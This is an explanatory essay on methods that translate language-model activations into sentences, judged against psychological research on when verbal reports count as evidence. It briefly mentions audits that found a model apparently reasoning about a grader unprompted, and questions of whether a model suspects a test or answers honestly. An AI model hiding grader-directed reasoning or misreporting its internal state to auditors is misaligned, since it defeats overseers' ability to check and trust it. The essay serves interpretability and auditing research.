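# When Natural-Language Descriptions of Model Activations Can Be Trusted as Reports

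## How a model's activations are turned into sentences

Activation verbalization is a group of methods that translate the internal state of a large language model into ordinary sentences. A language model computes with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A second language model, the verbalizer, takes one of those lists and writes a description of it. For example, it might write that the text is a rhyming couplet and that the next line will probably end in "rabbit". The model being described is called the target model, and in most published work the verbalizer starts out as a copy of it.

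By 2026, AI developers were using successors to two methods from early 2024 to inspect commercial models before release. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that researchers found cases in the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, where the model appeared to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Auditors who act on such a finding treat the verbalizer's sentence as a report of what the model was representing. Psychologists have long argued over when to trust a person's account of their own thinking, and the same question arises for descriptions of activations. The answer depends largely on how the method produces the description.

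### Layers, token positions and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at one word can take up information from earlier words, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the result as an accumulation. Each step adds its output to the vector already in place, so that after layer L

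h(L) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 1 to L

where h(0) is the vector the token started with. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position. A model with 36 layers therefore produces 3,600 activations while processing a prompt of 100 tokens, and each of them is typically thousands of numbers long.

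Anyone who runs an open model can print these numbers, but a single number in the list has no meaning of its own. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out one coordinate, so rotating the whole coordinate system would leave the relevant computation unchanged. A concept such as "French" seems to correspond to a direction spread across many coordinates. Models also seem to represent more concepts than an activation has coordinates, which forces the directions to overlap. This last idea, called the superposition hypothesis, is unconfirmed for large models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can have other causes.

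Older tools interpret an activation one piece at a time. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, but a researcher has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a weighted sum of items from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each item means. Verbalizers are meant to avoid this work by writing out the full interpretation. They introduce a new problem, because a language model will produce fluent text whatever vector it receives.

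*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sorts the methods by how the verbalizer learns to read activations. Self-decoding prompts use no training, activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, and natural language autoencoders learn without labels by reconstructing the activation.

### Self-decoding prompts

Anyone can hand a language model a passage and ask for a summary. A self-decoding prompt makes the same request with an activation in the passage's place. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general procedure:

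1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the activation at a chosen layer and token position.
2. If necessary, transform the saved vector, for instance to fit a different model.
3. Start the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the vector at X with the saved one, then let the model finish its computation and write.

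One experiment used the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The activation at the name's last token was taken from several early layers of Vicuna 13B, an open model, and each one was inserted into a prompt consisting of names and short descriptions. The model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" for layers 1 and 2, described a title held by queens for layer 4, and described Diana herself for layer 6, including her dates, marriage and humanitarian work. This suggests that the earliest layers have processed only "Wales" and that the following layers work backwards through the name.

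The dates may not have come from the activation, though. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that the computation after the insertion can add information, so the method shows what the model can decode from an activation using its remaining layers. At that point the model can no longer draw on the source prompt, but it can draw on its general knowledge. An activation that only identified Diana might produce the same sentence as one that also encoded 1961 and 1997.

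Their accuracy figures need a similar caveat. In a test on twelve kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency, the method clearly beat a trained probe on six. But the method was counted as successful if the right answer appeared at any insertion layer, and a user who doesn't already have the answer can't tell which layer's answer is right.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, built the same idea around a request to summarize a message. In the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2 they filled five placeholder tokens with copies of one activation, at layer 3, and had the reply open with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". On questions about the state of objects in a text adventure game, the descriptions were about as accurate as a probe with 100 training examples. But the model tended to run on. If a description reads "Mount Everest is a popular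 tourist attraction", the activation may have held all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the rest following as a likely continuation. They therefore gave every token of the description a relevancy score:

score = P(token | prompt, earlier tokens, activation inserted) − P(token | prompt, earlier tokens, nothing inserted)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it. Its score is the difference, 0.89. "Attraction", coming after "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", might have a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.68 without it. Its score is only 0.02 because the earlier words almost entirely account for its probability. A wrong word can also score high, because the score only measures how much inserting the activation raised the word's probability.

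The wording of the prompt is part of the method in both SelfIE and Patchscopes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) replaces SelfIE's request for a summary and Patchscopes' worked examples with direct questions. This allows all the methods to be compared on the same terms, but the scores are for adapted versions of SelfIE and Patchscopes.

### Oracles trained on questions and answers

Training a verbalizer requires activations paired with correct statements about them. Nobody has a stock of such statements, which is why these methods exist. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, worked around this by controlling what the activations would contain. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message, and saved the activations. A language model that could see the instruction then wrote questions and answers about the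 behaviour to expect. The verbalizer learned to produce the answer from the activations and the question. In part of the data, the researchers withheld the activations over the instruction itself, so the verbalizer had to detect the instruction's effects in the later activations. They made 16,732 examples, took the activations from layer 15 and inserted them at the verbalizer's first layer.

*LatentQA* accurately describes this dataset as "pseudo-labeled" in its published abstract, because each answer records what the instruction asked for. The activation is only assumed to carry the same information.

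Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and gave the approach its current name. Their oracle receives a prompt that names the source layer, then shows one question mark for each activation, then asks something in plain English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the vector at each question mark:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

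Here v is the activation from the target model, h is the vector already at the question mark, and the double bars stand for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, then adds the result to h. Karvonen and colleagues add to h because overwriting it, as Pan and colleagues did, made the vectors grow excessively during training. The formula discards the original length of v, so the oracle can report only on what the direction encodes.

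The training mixture has about a million examples. Some come from the LatentQA data and others from seven existing classification tasks, rephrased as yes-or-no questions. The largest new component is a prediction task. The researchers take the activations over a run of 1 to 20 tokens and train the oracle to write the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after the run. The answer never includes the tokens under the activations, so the oracle cannot succeed by naming them. Any text can supply these examples without a labeller, so the oracle trains on a far wider range of activations than the LatentQA instructions can provide.

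To test whether variety in the training tasks itself helps, Karvonen and colleagues kept the number of examples at 400,000 and used 60% of them for the prediction task. On most measures, this oracle beat one trained only on questions and classification, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. But part of the prediction task rewards recovering the surrounding text, and an oracle that can do this may answer later questions from the recovered text.

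The trained oracles can generalize beyond their training data. One target model had been fine-tuned to play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, yet it sometimes named the word when asked. This result doesn't establish how often the oracle's answers can be trusted. Its developers report that it often guesses wrong, and it was not trained to express doubt.

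In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced some of the guessing to the LatentQA questions. Training a model to give answers that the activation does not contain encourages it to make up answers. They changed four parts of the training recipe, working with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

For their new question set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a stretch of the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They also moved the prediction task from web text to text the target model had generated, fed in activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the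 insertion. Together, the four changes raised the score to 0.435. The oracle's answers became more specific, but it still hallucinates frequently. This training also teaches it to predict what the target model will write next, which is a different skill from describing the model's current state.

### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike oracles, which can train only on content for which somebody has an answer, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets its training signal from the activation itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text has presumably captured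 some of what the activation contained.

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector in four or five snippets. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces one token in that prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear adjustment at the end. In the main Claude experiments, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the model.

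Training begins with a warm start, because a verbalizer that is a plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it is first given a middle-layer vector in place of a token. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, on Korean history, breaks off in the middle of the name "Joseon". Claude's list includes the unfinished name, the formal style of a chronicle and the cabinet meeting that the story has just reached. The verbalizer learns to write such a list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

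During the warm start, Claude sees only the text, not the activation, and describes what it imagines a model reading that text would have in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases of unknown size. An NLA's descriptions therefore sound like accounts of inner processing from the start, before any reward has tied them to the activation, and they keep that style through the rest of training.

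After the warm start, both models train on the squared error

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the true activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step: given the descriptions, it shifts its weights so that ĥ moves closer to h. The verbalizer cannot learn in that way, because no gradient passes back through a choice of words. It learns by reinforcement. For each activation it writes a group of alternative descriptions (eight in Bazzani and Mossing's runs), and each earns a reward that rises as its squared error falls. Training then makes the descriptions that did better than the rest of their group more likely, and the others less.

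The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable English, so training could in principle produce a code that only the two models can use. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore penalize the verbalizer for moving away from its earlier way of writing, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They also put the reward on a logarithmic scale, originally to limit the effect of a few very large errors, but later found hints that the writing is better without the logarithmic scale.

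Progress in training shows up as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A toy case with two numbers per activation makes the scale clear. Let the data consist of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the mean is (0.5, 0.5). Guessing the mean every time gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose the reconstructor, working from the descriptions, returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first activation and (0.4, 0.8) for the second. The errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14, and the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. Perfect reconstruction would score 1 and guessing the mean 0. A reconstructor that swapped the two activations would score −3, so 0 is not a floor. The Claude NLAs reached roughly 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Whether a high figure makes the sentences true is a separate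 matter.

In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed the Consistency Lens, which has an architecture similar to Anthropic's. While the Anthropic work was under way, Chalnev independently developed a closely related system, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It also has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and is trained with a supervised warm start and reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

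Bazzani and Mossing have since changed the verbalizer's input. Their new version, built on Qwen3-8B, reads 28 layers at the chosen position and a weighted blend of the activations at all earlier positions, although the reconstructor still has to recover only layer 24. In a short final training phase, a language model acting as judge rewards claims that the text supports and penalizes false ones. When the judge was used from the start, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The new version does better on most of their tests, but its output no longer describes a single activation, and readers learn less from it about where in the model a piece of information was.

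| Method | Training of the verbalizer | How the activation goes in | What calls forth the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | None | Overwrites a placeholder at a chosen layer | Worked examples or an open phrase |
| SelfIE | None | Overwrites five placeholders at layer 3 | A request to summarize a message |
| LatentQA | Questions about a planted instruction | Overwrites placeholders at the first layer | A question |
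| Activation oracles | The same, plus yes-or-no tasks and text prediction | Rescaled and added after the second layer | A question |
| NLAs | Imitation of Claude's summaries, then reward for reconstruction | Replaces one token of the prompt | A fixed request for a description |

### Reading an activation and asking the model

An auditor could more simply ask the target model what it was doing. To find out whether it suspected a test, for example, the auditor could add the question "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an NLA. First, a model answering a follow-up question has access to the whole conversation and can draw conclusions that it had not drawn when it wrote the original response. Second, the reply is only as reliable as the model is honest, and the auditor may doubt its honesty. The verbalizer, by contrast,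 receives a single vector and is rewarded for conveying what that vector contains.

The first reason, that a verbalizer is less able to add inferences of its own, is weaker than it looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer it as speculation, and they concede elsewhere that a verbalizer could describe structure that the activation does not have. A verbalizer is a complete language model with everything the target model learned about the world, so it could answer from its own knowledge instead of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk with a question about which country a person called Alice comes from. The verbalizer might read the country from the target's activation, or it might recover only the name and answer from its own knowledge of Alice. Only the first route yields privileged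 information, meaning information available from the target's internal state but not from its input or from questioning it.

There is some evidence that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information the model fails to give when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 phrasings of the request. For almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the document itself. They conclude that the model has knowledge it cannot report. The result fits that conclusion, but training may also have made the verbalizer better than the original model at drawing such inferences.

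Oracles resemble the follow-up question more than NLAs do, because they also answer a question, and the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" could guess from the wording. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, without a question to suggest it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such unprompted mentions are stronger evidence. They are right as far as guessing from the question is concerned, but NLA descriptions can be wrong for other reasons.

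### What a single description claims

A description is grounded when it depends causally on the state it describes and would have been different if that state had been different. A confabulation is a fluent, plausible claim that the described state does not support. One description can contain both grounded claims and confabulations. For example, an NLA correctly identified the subject of a text about Korean historical records, but it also named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text does not mention. The frequency of confabulation varies with the kind of claim.

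The two terms are not exact opposites, either. Anthropic's account of activation oracles describes a hypothetical target model that has registered several facts about a user without putting them together. An oracle reads those facts from the activation and concludes that the user is Irish. This answer depends on the activation and would change with it, but it is false if taken to mean that the target model represents the user as Irish.

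It therefore helps to separate the claims in a description before judging it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first line of a couplet. A description of that activation, condensed to one sentence, might read: "The first line of a rhyming couplet has just ended, 'rabbit' is in place as the next rhyme, and it will steer how the second line ends."

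The opening words make an input claim, which is a claim about the text the model read. Anyone can check it against the prompt, and a verbalizer could get it right just by recovering the text. The statement that "rabbit" is already in place is a content claim, about what the activation represents at that moment. The word has not yet appeared in the couplet, so readers cannot check this claim against the prompt, though many would guess the same word from the carrot and the sound of "grab it". The last part is a process claim, about how the representation affects the output. It could be false even if the content claim were true, since a model can represent a word without using it. To test the process claim, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, rewrote the related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the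 target model's activation. The steering worked in about half of the attempts, with the second line typically ending in "mouse" or "house".

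## When psychologists accept a verbal report as evidence

People make process claims about themselves when they explain why they took a job or disliked a film. In the 1970s psychologists began checking such explanations against experiments and found that many were wrong. The dispute that followed produced fairly precise conditions for treating a report as evidence, including conditions on concurrency, direct access and reactivity.

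### Explanations that miss the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 male students memorize word pairs such as "ocean-moon". Later they asked the students to name a detergent, expecting that pair to bring "Tide" to mind. On average, the eight cues of this sort doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked the students to explain their answers, almost none mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

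When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs had influenced them, about a third of the students said they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had noticed any influence. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported it than the estimate allowed.

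In another study, 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than by looking back at how they made it. The knit or weave of a pair of stockings is a plausible reason to prefer it, while its place on the table is not. In an older experiment that fits this account well, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually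 set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which had not helped anyone, yet all of these people said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not. A twirling weight looks more like the solution, so it makes a more plausible cause.

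Nisbett and Wilson admitted several limits to their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which influences would have an effect were no better than their subjects'. A cue may also have been only one of several causes, so a student who mentioned his mother's detergent may have been naming a real cause. They had also questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, so their results could not rule out accurate reports from someone interrupted during the process.

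### Comparing subjects with observers

If people explain their own judgements with shared theories, outsiders who know the theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious application. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive, praised her academic record, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file predicted the same influences from one-line descriptions.

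| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The readers agreed closely with the observers on everything but were accurate only about intelligence, where the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to culture, which has clearer rules about what should count as a sign of intelligence than about what should make someone likeable. They also proposed a stricter definition of awareness, under which a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can produce from a general description.

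Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in a 1978 reply that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups (as summarized in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Such a comparison cannot establish what any particular person could observe. Suppose 20 of 100 students who learned "ocean-moon" answer "Tide". About 10 of them would have said it anyway, and those students may be right that they were thinking of their mothers' laundry. The experiment shows that the word pair influenced some students, but not which ones. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. The original correlations were fragile in any case, because each one in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor.

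People's agreement with observers is also weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that they lack access to their own cognitive processes. Suppose a reader remembers noticing the applicant's degrees and rating her more intelligent because of them. An observer who has never seen the file guesses that good degrees raise such ratings. Their answers match even though only the observer was guessing. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the test is confounded if similarity to observers counts as proof that people lack access.

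Shared errors are harder to dismiss. The readers made the same errors about liking as the observers did, which is unlikely if they were consulting a good memory. But this only suggests that the readers relied on theory when they answered. They might have remembered more if they had been asked a different question, or asked sooner.

The observer comparison is therefore informative mainly when the subject's report is reliably more accurate than the observers', because the subject must then be drawing on something they lack. If the reports are equally accurate, the subject may or may not have drawn on such information. The same logic applies to the input-only control, in which a verbalizer answers from the target's input text without its activations. A more accurate report still does not prove that the subject observed a mental process. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who knows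 that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back. He can explain his irritation better than an observer can, but only because he knows more about his own past.

### What short-term memory makes reportable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that researchers who record speech need a theory of how the speaker arrives at the words, just as an experimenter who weighs things needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. They treated a report as behaviour that researchers have to explain, like a reaction time, and gave it no special status as an observation of the mind.

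In their theory, people can report directly only what is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items, the ones they attended to most recently. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold "45", "7", a carried "3" and "315" at various points, and finally "765". They can say each of these aloud as it comes up, but not how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because that answer came from long-term memory in one step and left no intermediate result. The same is true of recognizing a face or using any skill practised until it is automatic.

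New items soon displace old ones. Some pass into long-term memory, but forming a lasting memory of a new item takes about eight to ten seconds, and a later search may fail or bring back something merely similar. Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much work lies between the item in memory and the spoken words:

- **Level 1:** The speaker says aloud something already in verbal form, such as a number in a calculation. This should leave the thinking unchanged.
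- **Level 2:** The speaker puts something non-verbal into words, such as a mental image. This takes time, so the task may go more slowly, but its steps should stay the same.
- **Level 3:** The speaker selects, infers or explains. This requires thoughts that the task did not, so it can change how the person does the task.

Answering a request for reasons usually requires the third kind of report. If a shopper thought "this pair feels smooth," she can report that. But if the position of the stockings influenced her without her attending to it, she has no memory of that influence and has to work out an answer when someone asks why she chose them. Some questions can only be answered this way. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson cite, the experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. Ericsson and Simon point out that no one could have remembered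 the answer, because the participants had never compared themselves with one another.

They reinterpret Maier's experiment similarly. The people who failed to mention the moving cord were those who had experienced the solution as a single step, and everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. This weakens the case that the hint was hidden from everyone, though it does not explain why some people credited the useless twirling.

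The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon reply that these are exactly the things people can report under their theory. The two sides still disagree about whether people can also observe the processes that connect one result to the next.

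The form of the question matters too. "Did you use X as a subgoal?" invites a yes, which a person can give without remembering anything. If a person who has only been asked to think aloud says "I was first trying to get X", the remark is much harder to explain without assuming that X was in memory.

### Concurrency, direct access and reactivity

Concurrency matters because short-term memory is overwritten quickly. A student who says "carry the 3" while multiplying is giving a concurrent report. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, some high-school students supported busing children between schools to achieve racial integration, until a persuasive classmate, working with the experimenters, argued most of them out of it. The experimenters then asked for their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students recalled having opposed busing from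 the start. Their reports were clearly not concurrent, and they described their present view while believing that they remembered an earlier one. A report given immediately after a task of a few seconds falls between these two cases, since part of what the person attended to may still be in memory.

Whether a report reflects direct access depends on where its content comes from. *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?* (Kellogg, 1982) found that people accurately described how they learned concepts when the task led them to test hypotheses deliberately, but not when they learned by automatically registering how often features occurred. People can report a hypothesis they hold in mind, but they have no such access to an automatic count, so they have to guess how they learned from it.

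Reactivity is the change that reporting causes in the process being reported. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked in silence. Those who talked took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. Their reports are acceptable for most purposes, because talking changed only their speed. Gagné and Smith got a different result with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. Players who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. Their reasons may have accurately described their new way of playing, but can't be used to infer how people play when they aren't asked for reasons.

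A report can pass one test and fail another. In the Tower of Hanoi study, people gave their reasons while they played, but giving reasons changed how they played. Reporting may also have changed behavior in a study by Dulany and O'Connell that Ericsson and Simon cite. People stated a rule before placing each card in one of two piles, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The rules may have guided the sorting all along, or stating a rule may have made people follow it.

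### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether the theory predicts which tasks are safe to combine with thinking aloud. Each of their 24 students did four tasks: adding three three-digit numbers, solving five-letter anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices). The study compared thinking aloud with working silently and with three kinds of report given after each problem.

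| Task | What the theory implied about thinking aloud | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Risky, because partial sums fill short-term memory | −14 points | +7% |
| Anagrams | Safe, perhaps slower | Not significant | +44% |
| Gambles | Safe, perhaps slower | +20 points | +22% |
| Raven's matrices | Risky, because pictures need translating into words | Not significant | +7% |

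The changes in time were significant for anagrams and gambles. The theory's predictions were correct for addition and anagrams but wrong for the other two tasks. A typical gamble offered a choice between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is worth slightly more on average ($2.32 against $2.21), but working this out requires tedious mental multiplication. Russo and colleagues suggest that students with an audience may have taken fewer shortcuts, although they call this speculation. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the exact sizes of the changes in accuracy are uncertain. Still, the task that thinking aloud changed most met all of Ericsson and Simon's conditions. Russo and colleagues recommend that researchers include a silent control group instead of relying on theory for reassurance.

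Later evidence was more favourable to thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, counted about 30 further studies supporting their view that thinking aloud leaves the sequence of thoughts intact, while describing or explaining one's thoughts can change it. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies. As Šekrst and Geld report, they found no detectable average effect of undirected thinking aloud on accuracy, whereas instructions to describe or explain were associated with changes in performance. This is good support for the distinction between the two kinds of instruction, but it is less useful for planning a particular experiment, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. For example, the two significant changes that Russo and colleagues found, a gain of 20 points and a loss of 14, average to a gain of only 3.

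Reports given afterwards did worse than thinking aloud. When students could see only their own answers, they mentioned 74% fewer thoughts about Raven's matrices than students who thought aloud. When they could see the original addition problem again, they reported more thoughts than those who thought aloud, 13.3 per problem against 10.1. Russo and colleagues suspect the students were partly working through the sum again and reporting the new steps as memories. The researchers had no perfect record of the original thoughts, so some of the extra ones may be real thoughts that the students who thought aloud left out. Reporting afterwards did not prevent reactivity either, since students who knew they would have to report later also performed differently on some tasks.

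Experiments on choice blindness do have a record to check reports against. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Many people did not notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Šekrst and Geld note that a follow-up analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices. The fluency of an explanation is therefore a poor sign of whether it is true. The experimenters needed their separate record of the original choice to show that the reports were wrong.

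A verbal report can draw partly on the state it describes and partly on what the situation suggests. In 2021, Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to compare people's reports with signals recorded from the brain. Both the internal evidence for a decision and the feedback people received influenced the reports. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and people could be highly confident in a wrong report. Direct access is therefore a matter of degree, and a speaker's confidence does not show how much of a report comes from it.

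### Applying the tests to verbalizers

Ericsson and Simon built their theory around human memory, and Šekrst and Geld argue that the theory does not transfer directly to natural language autoencoders. A person who thinks aloud reports what they are attending to while they work, whereas a verbalizer generates its description afterwards from a saved activation.

One difference is that the verbalizer reports on a computation it took no part in, whereas a student who says "carry the 3" is using that number to finish the sum. Šekrst and Geld call the verbalizer's account of what a state is for "a first-person presentation of a third-person interpretation". This makes the verbalizer more like Nisbett and Wilson's observers than their subjects, although it has a recording of the internal state, which those observers did not. Researchers can test whether it uses the recording.

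Delay harms human reports because memories fade and people fill the gaps. It is less of a problem for the verbalizer, because the stored copy of the activation it reads does not change. Nisbett and Wilson thought that interrupting a process as it occurred would be theoretically interesting but far removed from ordinary life. Saving an activation comes close to this without interrupting the target model. However, the copy covers only one layer and one token position, and a description may make claims about more than that.

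The most serious difference is that researchers have no agreed equivalent of human short-term memory in a language model. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, short-term memory holds the few things a person is currently working with, so a report of its contents tells us about the person's thinking. The attention step in each layer of a model shares only a name with human attention, because it does not set aside a few items for report. A verbalizer might correctly read information that the target model never uses, and still mislead anyone who takes the description as an account of how the model reached its answer.

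The three levels of verbalization don't apply neatly to activations either. An activation is never in words, so every description of one involves at least some translation. Nobody can tell from the text alone which parts of a description are translation and which are inference.

The theory's predictions about which reports are safe therefore do not transfer to descriptions of activations. Researchers still need to explain how the reporter produced the words, because that requirement never depended on human memory. Whether a report is concurrent depends on which part of the computation the saved activation covers. To test whether the reporter has direct access, researchers need a second reporter that has the same background knowledge but not the activation. To test for reactivity, they can use the control that Russo and colleagues recommended and run the target model with and without the request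 for a report.

Researchers who study models also have better records to check reports against than psychologists do. Johansson and colleagues had one recorded choice per trial, whereas anyone with access to a model's internals can save its activations, change them and run the model again. Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't test claims about what an activation does, so they want researchers to use this access to test them.

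## Concurrency: which moment of the computation a description covers

The target model computes an activation while it processes a text, and the verbalizer describes the saved activation later. The description is still based on evidence from the time of the computation. Similarly, a blood sample drawn at noon shows the patient's blood sugar at noon, even if the laboratory analyses it the next day.

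For a language model, a "moment" has two coordinates, a token position and a layer. Information passes only from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so

h(L, t) = a function of tokens 1 to t only, as computed by layers 1 to L

where h(L, t) is the activation after layer L at position t. Nothing later in the text can affect it. Psychologists have no such guarantee: the students who changed their minds about busing recalled their new opinion as their old one.

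The guarantee applies to the activation, not to the sentence describing it. A natural language autoencoder first learns to write descriptions by imitating lists of what a model would need to predict the next words. If its description mentions something about to happen, the target model may have represented it in advance, or the verbalizer may have predicted it.

### Asking the model afterwards

A follow-up question starts a new computation, which is not guaranteed to access the representation behind the original decision, as *What Would Falsify It* (2026) points out. The model could construct a plausible story from its answer alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) makes the same point about explanations that models give when prompted. People's retrospective accounts have a milder form of this problem. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal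 protocol analysis* (2000) reports that they contain more about the final choice and less about the steps before it than accounts given during the task.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model may draw new conclusions when asked. Suppose a transcript contains a suspiciously convenient email, a generic company name and a deadline that falls at just the right time. While working, the model may register each of these without drawing any conclusion. An auditor who later asks whether the task was a test prompts the model to put them together. Its "yes" would be a sound judgement about the transcript but a false report of what it had represented earlier. The argument holds on this point, because an activation saved during the task cannot contain a conclusion that the model drew only when asked.

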